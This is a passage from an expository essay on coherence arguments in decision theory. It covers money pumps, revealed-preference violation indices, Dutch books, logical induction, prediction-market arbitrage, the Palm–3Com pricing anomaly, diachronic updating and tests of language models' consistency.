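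Thornley replies that the owner can follow a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After refusing the album at the third offer, they won't take the album minus a dollar at the fourth. They can refuse everything and keep the egg. Gustafsson objects to this kind of policy because a rejected option should make no difference once it is no longer available.

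But the policy requires much less than the resolution that would save the recruit, who has to turn down C while preferring it to A. The owner of the egg only has to pick one of two options they don't rank. Thornley proves that the policy never requires more than this if the agent knows the offers in advance, reasons backwards, and has transitive strict preferences (whenever it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). So the case for completeness is considerably weaker than the case against cycles.

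In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell give a different argument for completeness. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a veto. John likes pepperoni pizza best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They share one pizza and swap it only if both approve. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, because John would veto the first swap and David the second.

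They could do better by signing a contract under which each may have to give up a veto. They would choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them.

The loss in this example depends on the committee trading only for immediate improvements. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a forward-looking rule under which an agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and chooses any that was not worse than another available plan at an earlier stage. He proves that agents who follow this rule avoid sure losses and never pass up sure gains, even when chance affects what happens.

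Petersen argues that such an agent doesn't end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. He gives the example of a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat the hay, but the water was just as acceptable to it at the start. If options the agent had never considered keep appearing, its past choices can restrict later ones, but he shows that some options always remain unranked.

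Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, replaces completeness and transitivity with a weaker requirement. A chain of options, each at least as good as the next, must not return to its start if any step is a strict preference. Preferences meet this requirement exactly when someone could fill in their gaps to get a complete, transitive ranking, much as probabilities are coherent when some probability function fits them. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists require only that such a completion exists. By that standard, a gap in someone's preferences is not a contradiction.

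### Prices and purchases

Economists usually observe what people buy, not which of two options they say they prefer. Lanier and colleagues give an example that works with two drinks:

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 tea, 2 coffees | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 teas, 1 coffee | $5 | $4 |

A shopper who buys one basket when another costs no more reveals a preference for the first. Here the shopper reveals a preference for each basket over the other. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out this cycle and longer ones. More exactly, it requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from basket X to basket Y, the shopper did not buy Y when X was cheaper.

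Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when some utility function makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford. The utility function gives each basket a number, with higher numbers for larger baskets. No such function fits the two weeks of purchases in the table.

Afriat's efficiency index is one of several measures of how serious a violation is. Under this measure, a purchase reveals a preference only over baskets that would have cost at most a fraction e of the money spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e that leave no violation. In the example it is 0.8, because each time the basket not bought would have cost 80% of the money spent.

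Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead calculate what a trader could extract. In each week, the trader buys the basket the shopper passed up and sells the shopper the dearer one. With p for the prices, x for the basket bought, and the baskets taken in order around the cycle, the money pump index is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + … + pₙ·xₙ].

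The trader makes $1 each week, and the shopper spends $10 in total, so the index is 2/10, or 20%.

The two measures agree in this example but can differ greatly. Echenique and colleagues describe a cycle of three purchases that can cost 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. At the first two purchases, the next basket in the cycle costs the same as the one bought, and at the third it costs 1 cent. A trader could extract 99 cents of the $1.20, or 82.5%, but the efficiency index is a perfect 1, because the slightest reduction in e breaks the cycle at one of the ties. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random avoids the ties, but the two measures still aren't equivalent.

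Lanier and colleagues prove an equality that resembles the one for Dutch books. The most a trader can extract from the shopper equals the least the shopper could have overspent under any well-behaved utility function, assuming the shopper's tastes stay the same and satisfaction adds up over time. In the tea and coffee example, that amount is $2. Whatever the shopper's tastes, buying each basket in the other week would have given the same total satisfaction for $2 less.

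The assumption of stable tastes matters because a trader can also profit when tastes change. Suppose a shopper buys one of each of two goods at $1 each and then, during a holiday, two of each at $2 each. A trader who swaps these baskets loses $2 the first time and gains $4 the second, but the shopper may just want more during the holiday. These purchases satisfy the axiom. A trader who must not lose money in any round cannot profit from them, and Lanier and colleagues prove a matching equality for traders under this restriction.

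Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of food purchases by 494 American households. They found that 396 households violated the axiom, but the typical index was only about 6%, or $12.80 out of average monthly spending of $213. Price errors, such as unrecorded coupons, could account for violations of that size. When they simulated random purchases with the same budgets, only three or four households violated the axiom. Satisfying it can therefore be easy, and a good score means little unless someone choosing badly with the same budgets would have violated the axiom.

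*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* examines only cycles of up to four purchases, because 26 four-week periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles, too many to check. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the average and median money pump index over all violations are computationally hard to find.

### Cycles in language models' choices

Language models have done well on tests with budgets. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 25 spending decisions in each of four areas: risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than for people in comparable experiments. But each decision involved only two goods, and Andrews suggests that richer problems would be a harder test.

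*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100 simulations each of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, on decisions about risk and about sharing. All four scored significantly higher than random choices, so these budgets could detect at least some bad decision-making. Qwen scored higher than people on sharing, and Llama scored lower than people on risk.

Tests of the axioms of expected utility have given worse results. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, though models that reasoned more before answering complied much better. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had found that larger models largely satisfy such axioms, but Ajayi and colleagues (2026) still found substantial incoherence when they varied the questions. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed how to construct money pumps from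 models' intransitive preferences and Dutch books from their probabilities, and proposed correcting the outputs afterwards.

A model can avoid cycles and still choose inconsistently in ways that a check for cycles alone would miss. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models' choices between investment portfolios and found that cycles were rare, but that models often favoured one of two identical portfolios because of its label or its position in the question.

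When cycles occur, they may come from a mixture of orderings that are each consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a model that sometimes ranks A above B above C, and at other times B above C above A. If it uses the first ordering to compare A with B and the second to compare A with C, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a true ranking exists, at least one of those answers is wrong, but the model has no stable cycle for a trader to exploit. Starting from A, it accepts C only when using the second ordering. It then trades C for B under either ordering, but pays to trade B for A only when using the first. The trader would have to repeat the first and last offers until the right ordering came up.

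## When a possible sure loss becomes a real one

A system that gives A and "not A" a probability of 0.6 each loses 20 cents if it buys a $1 ticket on each for 60 cents. It loses nothing if it makes no bets, and it makes 20 cents if it sells both tickets at that price. The Dutch book theorem shows only that the losing trades exist. Whether the system makes them depends on how it bets and who it trades with.

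### What the loser has to do

A possible sure loss becomes real only if the system trades at the probabilities it states, and there can be good reasons not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who must post odds on a statement they know is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but they don't know which. They may reasonably be 50% confident of it. But if they price a $1 bet on it at 50 cents, they are sure to lose money to anyone who knows the answer, while a price of $1 or $0 might be exactly right. They could therefore post a coherent price without having coherent confidence. Likewise, if a language model states one probability and trades on another, nobody can use the stated one to take its money.

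The system also has to take whichever side the bettor chooses. Prices that add up to more than $1 lose money for a buyer but make money for a seller. If the system only sells tickets, it collects $1.20 for two 60-cent tickets and pays out $1. Bookmakers make their living by selling tickets on all the horses in a race at prices that add up to more than $1.

A third requirement is that the system judge each ticket as if it held no others. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* finds an objection to this assumption in a 1978 paper by Kyburg and, more prominently, in Schick's 1986 work. Maher has also raised it. Suppose the system has already bought the ticket on A for 60 cents, and the bettor then offers it the ticket on "not A". The two tickets together are worth exactly $1. If the one it holds is worth 60 cents, the other adds only 40 cents, so the system should refuse to pay 60. A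 system that prices tickets this way never pays more than $1 for the pair. Its probabilities are still incoherent, and the price it will pay for "not A" depends on which ticket the bettor offers first.

Bets can interfere with each other more directly. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines an agent who has bet heavily that they will buy no more bets today. That agent may turn down any further bet, however good the price.

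Even a system that meets all these conditions can refuse to bet. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, reports Maher's objection that when a Dutch book's bets come at different times, the victim will foresee the book and refuse to bet. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter had tried in 1976 to rule out refusal. They imagined someone who must post prices and then accept whatever stakes and sides an opponent dictates. But the opponent might still choose the wrong sides, by mistake or out of kindness. The Encyclopedia entry concludes that a loss follows only if the system is forced to bet and the opponent wants to win as much as possible and plays optimally. Market makers, who have to keep quoting prices at which others may trade, probably come closest to this situation.

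The stakes matter as well. Large ones may frighten the victim away, and Ramsey already noted a "reluctance to bother with trifles".

### The same numbers can guarantee a gain

Hájek parodies the usual argument with the Czech book, a Dutch book with every trade reversed. In the parody, everyone ought to break the laws of probability, because people who break them can find fair-looking bets that guarantee a gain, which people who obey the laws can't do. If the original argument is good, this one seems equally good, and the two cancel out.

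His repair, which adds favourable bets to the fair ones, changes only the last answer:

| Bets accepted | Probabilities | Can a set of bets guarantee a loss? | Can a set of bets guarantee a gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair only | Incoherent | Yes | Yes |
| Fair only | Coherent | No | No |
| Fair or favourable | Incoherent | Yes | Yes |
| Fair or favourable | Coherent | No | Yes |

The parody fails because coherent people can now also be sure of a gain, if somebody offers foolish prices. They still can't be sure of a loss, by the same averaging argument that proves the converse of the Dutch book theorem.

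The repair saves the comparison between coherent and incoherent people, but it doesn't predict who will lose money. The Encyclopedia's entry points out that someone surrounded by "Czech bookies", who guarantee their own losses, would do well to be incoherent. But opponents who are trying to win would offer an incoherent system a sure gain only by mistake.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

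The system can protect itself without working out which of its two probabilities to change, by refusing to pay more than 50 cents for either ticket. A bettor who sells it both tickets then receives at most $1 and has to pay out $1. The system can keep selling at 60 cents, since those sales don't expose it to a sure loss. If its probabilities were 0.4 and 0.4, it would have to raise its selling prices to 50 cents.

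The guaranteed profit L(p) from the Dutch book calculation tells the system how much protection it needs in general. Suppose it buys at a margin m below each stated probability and sells at m above it. The bettor then gives up m on every dollar of stake, whichever way they trade, and the guaranteed profit falls from L(p) to

L(p) − m.

A margin equal to L(p) therefore removes the sure loss. For 0.6 and 0.6, the margin is 10 cents, so the system buys at 50 cents and sells at 70. For the three answers about stock returns, a little over one cent is enough.

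The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory on such pairs of prices in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Someone's lower probability for A is the highest price at which they would buy a $1 ticket on A, and their upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell one. An ordinary probability is the special case where the two are equal. In Walley's terms, prices avoid a sure loss when at least one probability function fits between the lower and upper probability of every proposition. Buying at 50 cents and selling at 60 avoids a sure loss because assigning 0.5 to both A and not-A fits.

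Walley also has a stricter requirement, which those prices fail. Buying "not A" for 50 cents and selling A for 50 cents both win 50 cents if A is false and lose 50 cents if A is true. So a system that will pay 50 cents for "not A" is in effect willing to sell A for 50 cents, even though its official selling price is 60 cents. The official price is therefore misleading, but nobody can extract a sure profit from the discrepancy.

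A wide enough spread makes any system safe from Dutch books. A system that buys only at $0 and sells only at $1 will never lose money, but it will hardly ever trade. The spread also doesn't correct the stated probabilities.

### Finding the right combination

A bettor who exploits answers of 0.6 for A and 0.6 for "not A" needs no information about A, but must know that exactly one of the two tickets will pay. That is obvious in this case, but other logical relations are much harder to see. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara argued in 1979 that even people who are forced to bet may have reason to think nobody will exploit them, if doing so requires knowing a very complicated logical truth.

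*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, only one probability is coherent (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), but someone who hasn't computed the digit might sensibly say 10%. A bettor who also hasn't computed it can tell that 10% is incoherent and that a sure profit exists, but can't tell whether to bet for or against the claim.

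Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 to relax the laws of probability for people with limited time to think. Under his proposal, someone who hasn't yet proved that A implies B may give B a lower probability than A. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what probabilities to give before there is a proof, and they limit the exploiter instead.

In the logical induction model, a reasoner posts a price for every mathematical statement each day and has to buy and sell at those prices, while a slow process publishes theorems. A trader sees the prices and places orders, but the time needed to compute the orders for day n may grow only polynomially with n (for example, as n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). Each day, the trader's holdings have a value in every world that the theorems published so far haven't ruled out. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, over all days, never fall below some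 fixed limit but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the most the trader could lose at any point is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, the trader is ahead, and the profit grows by 50 cents a day forever. The trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, and the process proves "A or B" without ever settling either one. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

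The orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the statement "this statement's price is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents, sell it at any other price, and profit every time. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling neither buys nor sells at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any process that publishes theorems, some computable way of setting prices satisfies their criterion. Over time, these prices converge to coherent values. If an efficient program generates a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof takes far longer than n days to appear.

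The algorithm is impractical, as its inventors say, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. Changing a reasoner's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. A logical inductor could post 0.6 and 0.6 for its first million days and lose money on every one of them. So the criterion is a reasonable standard for a reasoner that keeps improving, but it can't be used to excuse or condemn any particular set of answers that a judge has collected.

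### Arbitrage on Polymarket

In prediction markets, we can measure how much money people make from prices that don't fit together. On Polymarket, a Yes share in a question pays $1 if the answer is yes, and a No share pays $1 if it is no. Anyone can deposit $1 and receive one share of each. If one user will pay 60 cents for Yes and another will pay 60 cents for No, a third can create the pair for $1 and sell it for $1.20.

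Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, examined 86 million bids in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They estimate that traders made about $40 million from such mismatches:

| Trades | Profit |
|---|---|
| Buying Yes and No on one question for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Selling Yes and No on one question for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
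| Buying Yes on every outcome of an event | $11.1 million |
| Buying No on every outcome of an event | $17.3 million |
| Selling Yes, or selling No, on every outcome | $0.6 million |
| Combining two different markets | $0.1 million |

The most profitable trade is possible when the Yes prices add up to more than $1. If three candidates' Yes shares cost 40 cents each and their No shares cost 60 cents each, a trader can buy all three No shares for $1.80. Two of the candidates will lose, so the No shares together pay $2.

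The most successful account made $2 million in 4,049 transactions, and the biggest traders' activity looked automated. But users captured only about 1% of the profit that Saguillo and colleagues think was available on individual questions about the US election.

Logical relations between markets were hard to find. The researchers had a language model examine 46,360 pairs of markets about the US election, and it classified 1,576 pairs as dependent. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and a manual check reduced them to 13. The model had often confused the popular vote with the electoral college, or treated a market on one swing state as if it settled the whole election. Traders made money from only five of the 13 pairs. One pair offered 6,630 opportunities, but the maximum profit per cross-market opportunity averaged about $100.

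Some of the $40 million was probably not risk-free. A trader can't buy both shares at the same instant, and the study treats purchases by one account within about an hour as a single operation. Someone who bought Yes at 45 cents and then got No at 45 cents half an hour later may have been lucky with the price. The study also finds at least one mismatch in 7,051 of 17,218 questions, but it infers prices from completed trades. It carries an old price forward for up to two and a half hours and then sets it to zero, so some of these mismatches may never have been available to trade. A later study of basketball markets, *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026), uses snapshots of the standing offers instead.

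A mismatch also doesn't show that any one person is incoherent. The user who pays 60 cents for Yes and the one who pays 60 cents for No may each have coherent probabilities and simply disagree. One will gain 40 cents and the other will lose 60, so the two together are sure to lose 20 cents.

### Palm and 3Com

A contradiction between prices can be public, simple and large, and still last for months. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers, on the stock market. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Each 3Com share therefore seemed to include a claim to about 1.525 Palm shares, plus a stake in a profitable business that held more than $10 in cash and securities per 3Com share.

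Lamont and Thaler (2003) recount in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that Palm shares closed the first day at $95.06. That should have made a 3Com share worth at least $145, but it closed at $81.81. The prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion. *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* reported the anomaly the next day, but it continued for 47 trading days, until 3Com announced that the tax authorities had approved the plan. Lamont and Thaler found five other clear cases among 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000.

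To profit, a trader had to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them and returning them later. Few shares were available to borrow. Brokers and institutions generally agreed not to lend any until some time after the first sale. Those who could borrow them paid up to 35% a year, by one estimate, and the lender could demand the shares back at any time. As more shares reached short sellers, the gap shrank. By July, short sales had reached 147.6% of the Palm shares on the market, which is possible because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again.

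Palm had one price for buyers and another for short sellers. On 17 March a share cost $55.25, but a trader who bet against Palm until November using options (contracts to buy or sell shares later at a fixed price) could in effect sell it for only $39.12. At the lower price, the implied value of the rest of 3Com was slightly positive, and the sure profit had almost vanished. Lamont found a few exploitable prices and made money from them, though he and Thaler suspect the opportunities were small. They conclude that the share prices were badly wrong even though traders could make little money by correcting them.

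Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, reply that the prices never contradicted each other, because a traded Palm share and one held by 3Com were different assets. The owner of a traded share could lend it out for a fee, which by their data reached 60% a year, but 3Com couldn't legally lend its shares. If a traded share costs $100 and will earn $28 in fees before the handover, a share held by 3Com is worth only $72. 3Com could also have cancelled the handover. In an earlier study of 84 cases in which a company seemed to be worth less than its stake in a subsidiary, the prices failed to converge in 30%.

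This could explain a large gap, but the gap on the first day was at least 44%. Even if the rest of 3Com had been worth nothing, that day's prices valued a Palm share inside it at $53.65 at most, compared with a traded price that was far higher. The fees also can't explain every investor's behaviour. Each share that someone borrows and sells gets a new owner, so at any moment some investors hold shares that they aren't lending. On 17 March those investors could have used options to get the same exposure to Palm until November for 23% less, whether or not 3Com went through with its plan. Cherkes and colleagues call these owners the one remaining puzzle, and suggest that the owners may have doubted the handover would happen. That doubt would be a reason to prefer Palm to 3Com, but not to prefer Palm shares to the cheaper options.

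## Which answers have to agree with each other

The argument over Palm was about whether two prices were prices of the same thing, and anyone accused of incoherence can raise a similar doubt. The proof that some answer is wrong requires a single set of right answers that covers everything the judge compares. Judges usually assume that the answers are about the same world, rest on the same evidence and come from one system, and that the questions are related in the way they appear to be. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the system has made no mistake.

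In the simplest case, two answers seem to conflict but are about different subjects. A forecaster who says on Monday that rain tomorrow is 60% likely, and on Tuesday that a dry day tomorrow is 60% likely, is forecasting two different days. A model that gives Sherlock Holmes's address and also says that he never existed has answered one question about the stories and one about history. To avoid such mismatches, Paleka and colleagues give each forecasting question a date and detailed criteria for settling it. When they combine two questions, they set the new date by a fixed rule, such as taking the later of the two.

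### Two people with one bank account

In a 1991 paper, Christensen considered a bettor who trades with two people at once. His example was himself and his wife, who was more pessimistic about the weather. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance of sun and she thinks there is a 40% chance. The bettor sells him a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it is sunny, and buys an identical ticket from her for 40 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, so the couple's joint account loses 20 cents.

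The accuracy argument also works against the couple. Whether or not the sun shines, their combined Brier score is the same as that of a single system that gives 0.6 to A and 0.6 to "not A", and they would have done better if both had said 50%. *Should we agree?* (2022) explains why the two cases match. The laws of probability require one person to give the same probability to two propositions that must, by logic, be true or false together. For betting and scoring, two people's views of one proposition have the same structure. The essay credits Matthew Kopec with the general result that whenever members of a group disagree about a proposition, they would be certain to improve their total score by all adopting a particular single probability.

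Yet each spouse may be coherent, like the two Polymarket users who bid 60 cents for opposite shares. The spouses may have read different forecasts, or started from different but equally reasonable opinions. Christensen concluded that a joint Dutch book doesn't show that anyone is irrational.

It can still show that someone is wrong, depending on what makes a probability right. If the sunny day has an objective chance, it has only one at any moment, so at least one spouse is off by 10 percentage points or more. The number of people matters only if the judge measures answers against the evidence each person has. The same distinction decides what happens when one system answers at two different times:

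| What makes an answer right | Two people at the same moment | One system before and after new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | One right answer for both | One right answer for both |
| Objective chance | One right answer for both | May differ, because chances change |
| The evidence | May differ, if their evidence differs or permits more than one probability | May differ, because the evidence has changed |

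Like the couple, separate conversations with a language model have no access to each other's answers. But they use the same trained model, and if the instructions are also the same, only the question differs. Paleka and colleagues ask the model each question separately, so their checks compare answers across conversations. That seems fair, because the model has the same evidence in each one.

Andrews advises giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions and testing coherence only among those answers, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. This is sensible for preferences, since a model told to play a cautious investor and then a reckless one ought to choose differently, and for probabilities if the roles come with different background information. But the year of a battle doesn't depend on the role, so a model should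 give the same year whether it is playing a historian or a journalist.

Keeping to one role doesn't guarantee coherence either. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a specialist persona, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made its spending decisions substantially less consistent. Coherent answers in one role are therefore weak evidence of coherence in another. If one company pays for the bets made in every role, a trader can buy from one role and sell to another, as with the couple's joint account.

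### Planning to change one's mind

A forecaster who gives a candidate a 60% chance on Monday and, after a scandal, a 40% chance on Friday has done nothing wrong. Coherence over time concerns how someone plans to respond to new evidence. The usual rule, conditionalization, is that someone who learns evidence E, and nothing more, should give hypothesis H the probability they previously gave to "H given E".

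The philosopher David Lewis found a Dutch book against anyone who plans, after learning E, to give H a probability different from their current probability for H given E. Paul Teller published it in 1973 and credited Lewis. Suppose an agent gives E a probability of 0.5 and "H given E" a probability of 0.6, but plans to give H only 0.5 after learning E. The bettor sells the agent a conditional ticket on H for 60 cents. It pays $1 if E and H are both true, pays nothing if E is true and H is false, and refunds the 60 cents if E is false. If E is true, the agent will then think the ticket is worth only 50 cents, and the bettor buys it back at that price.

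So far the agent loses 10 cents if E is true and nothing if it is false. To spread the loss, the bettor also sells the agent a ticket that pays 10 cents if E is true, at the fair price of 5 cents:

| | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket on H | −10 cents | 0 |
| Side bet on E | +5 cents | −5 cents |
| Total | −5 cents | −5 cents |

In general, the sure loss per dollar of stake is

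P(E) × [P(H given E) − planned probability of H].

If the planned probability is too high instead of too low, the bettor reverses the trades. The bettor can build the conditional ticket from two ordinary ones, one that pays $1 if E and H are both true and one that pays 60 cents if E is false. Each costs 30 cents at the agent's probabilities. Conversely, Skyrms proved in 1987 that an agent who follows conditionalization is safe from such books.

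The bettor has to place the side bet before anyone knows whether E is true, and so has to know the agent's plan in advance. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that without such a plan there is no Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a further side bet can sometimes cover the risk that the agent won't follow the plan, but only if the agent gives that risk a definite probability. So a judge who sees 0.6 for "H given E" on Monday, and 0.5 for H on Tuesday after E has come true, can't infer a sure loss, because the agent may have reconsidered without having planned to.

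The possible pieces of evidence also have to exclude one another. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that if they overlap, conditionalization itself can lead to a sure loss. Suppose at least one of two switches is on, and the three possible combinations are equally likely, so the probability that both are on is 1/3. A friend will name a switch that is on. Given that the left switch is on, the probability that both are on is 1/2, and the same is true for the right switch. Someone who updates on the named switch being on will raise that probability from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever switch the friend names. A bettor can buy a ticket from them today for 33 cents that pays $1 if both switches are on, and sell it back tomorrow for 50 cents.

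The person has overlooked that the friend could have named either switch if both were on. If the friend would have picked one at random in that case, the probability that both are on, given that the friend named the left one, is still 1/3. The statements "the friend names the left switch" and "the friend names the right switch" can't both be true, so updating on them is safe. A judge who tests how a model updates must also carefully describe how the new information was chosen.

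### Expecting to disagree with oneself

In 1984 van Fraassen proposed a stronger requirement, which he called Reflection. Someone's probability for A, on the supposition that they will give A a probability of r at some later time, should now be r:

P(A given that my later probability for A is r) = r.

A forecaster who is certain they will say 70% tomorrow should therefore say 70% today. A share price in an efficient market behaves similarly, because if everybody knew it would rise tomorrow, it would rise today. Lewis's Dutch book also works against someone who violates Reflection if we replace E with "my later probability for A is r".

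But some violations of Reflection are plainly sensible. William Talbott imagined a woman who had spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. She eats spaghetti about one day in ten, and expects that in a year she will have forgotten this dinner and will give it a probability of 10%. Reflection would require her to lower her probability to 10% now. In Christensen's example, someone has just taken a drug that will make them believe, an hour from now, that they can fly, but they shouldn't start believing it now.

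The woman who forgets her dinner is exploitable even though neither of her answers is unreasonable. A bettor can sell her a $1 ticket on the spaghetti for 99 cents and, if she forgets, buy it back a year later for 10 cents. Yet both her 99% today and her 10% a year later fit the evidence she has at the time. In the drug case, only the later answer is unreasonable.

Many philosophers want to keep Lewis's argument for conditionalization without accepting van Fraassen's for Reflection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts. Christopher Hitchcock observes that the bettor in the spaghetti case has to remember the first bet after the woman has forgotten it, and so uses information she lacks. That difference is absent in the drug case, where the victim's memory is intact. Rachael Briggs notes that Lewis's bets lose money in every possible world, whereas van Fraassen's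 lose only in worlds where the person has the beliefs in question. Briggs therefore considers violating Reflection a sign of self-doubt rather than incoherence. Mahtani replies in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that this test sets too high a standard for coherence and wrongly counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherent. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), argues that the difference is that van Fraassen's Dutch book needs assumptions of infallibility that Lewis's doesn't.

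Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, argues that it can be perfectly rational to expect a shift in opinion that violates Reflection, but that under suitable conditions it is irrational to bring one about. This fits the examples well, since the person who has taken the drug is right to distrust their future opinion, but their decision to take it needs defending.

Christensen returned to the example of the couple to reject all books over time as tests of rationality. If the wife is replaced with the husband's later self, the joint book becomes a book over time. He argued that if two people can disagree without either being at fault, one person's opinions at different times can also disagree without fault. Christensen accepts that this argument removes the main support for conditionalization.

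Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, accepts that the cases are alike but draws the opposite conclusion. Two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different totals because one of them has skipped a line without noticing. Someone who adds up the bill twice and gets two totals has the same problem. Miller compares both to a fault in a computer network, where a broken component sends different values to different machines undetected. Since such a fault can produce contradictions at one moment, over time or between people, he sees no principled reason to count only Dutch books made at one moment.

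The bill and weather examples seem to support different conclusions because a bill has only one correct total. If two totals for the same bill differ, at least one is wrong, no matter who calculated them or when, but two different forecasts may each be right given the evidence they were based on.

### How much a foreseeable change can cost

If a prediction model will learn from new data, its current prediction, P, should equal Q, the average of the predictions it would make after each possible set of new data, weighted by the probability it now gives that data. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a bettor can extract from a model when P and Q differ. Let D be the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event.

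Take the agent from Lewis's book, and suppose it gives "H given not E" a probability of 0.4 and plans to follow that if E is false. Its current probability for H is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Its expected future probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, so D is 0.05. The bettor makes three trades:

1. Today, sell the agent a $1 ticket on H for 50 cents.
2. Today, buy from the agent, for 45 cents, a contract that pays whatever the agent thinks the ticket is worth tomorrow.
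3. Tomorrow, buy the ticket back at that price.

Tomorrow the agent owes exactly as much on the contract as it gets for the ticket, so it is left with today's loss of 5 cents. Larger stakes would increase the loss, but Reason and colleagues require the agent to have enough money at every stage to cover the most it could owe on what it has sold. If it starts with $1 and the stake is S, it has 1 − S × D after today's trades and could owe as much as S. The largest permitted stake is therefore 1/(1 + D), and the sure loss, as a share of the agent's wealth, is

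D/(1 + D).

For this agent, that is about 4.8%. Even if D is 1, its highest possible value, the bettor can take only half of the agent's money.

No other set of trades in these contracts can take more from the agent. Each trade is fair by the agent's probabilities when it happens, so a sure loss L can be at most D times the range between the best and worst payouts of the tickets on the target that the agent buys and sells today. Because the agent must cover its debts, that range is at most 1 − L. So L ≤ D(1 − L), which gives L ≤ D/(1 + D).

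The formula covers bets on the target and bets on the new data, but not conditional bets that combine them. If the agent planned to give H a probability of 0.5 after "not E" as well, its expected future probability would equal its current one, 0.5, and D would be zero. The agent would still lose 5 cents to Lewis's book. A positive D also doesn't show that either prediction is inaccurate, as Reason and colleagues point out.

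### Questions that are not related as they seem

A judge can also report a false contradiction by misdescribing how the questions are related. "Women will hold over half of the US Senate in 2035" and "women will hold less than half" are not negations of each other, because women could hold exactly 50 of the 100 seats. A model may be right to give the two statements probabilities that add up to 95%, but a judge who treats them as negations will count this as an error.

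Conditional questions are especially easy to misread. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.2, and the probability that a match is cancelled if it rains is 0.9. The probability of rain and cancellation is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the judge records the model's answer of 0.9 as an answer about "rain and cancellation", the model appears to rate this combination as more likely than rain itself. If the model instead misreads the conditional question as asking about both events and answers 0.18, the check that multiplies the probabilities will fail too. That answer is wrong for the question the judge asked, but the model's probabilities for the weather and the match may still be coherent.

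Paleka and colleagues used a language model to write most of their related questions. They then used a second model call to reject sets that didn't fit the intended pattern, such as a supposed negation whose criteria weren't the opposite of the original's. To avoid bizarre combinations, such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice production by 2040, they had a model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check that combines questions.

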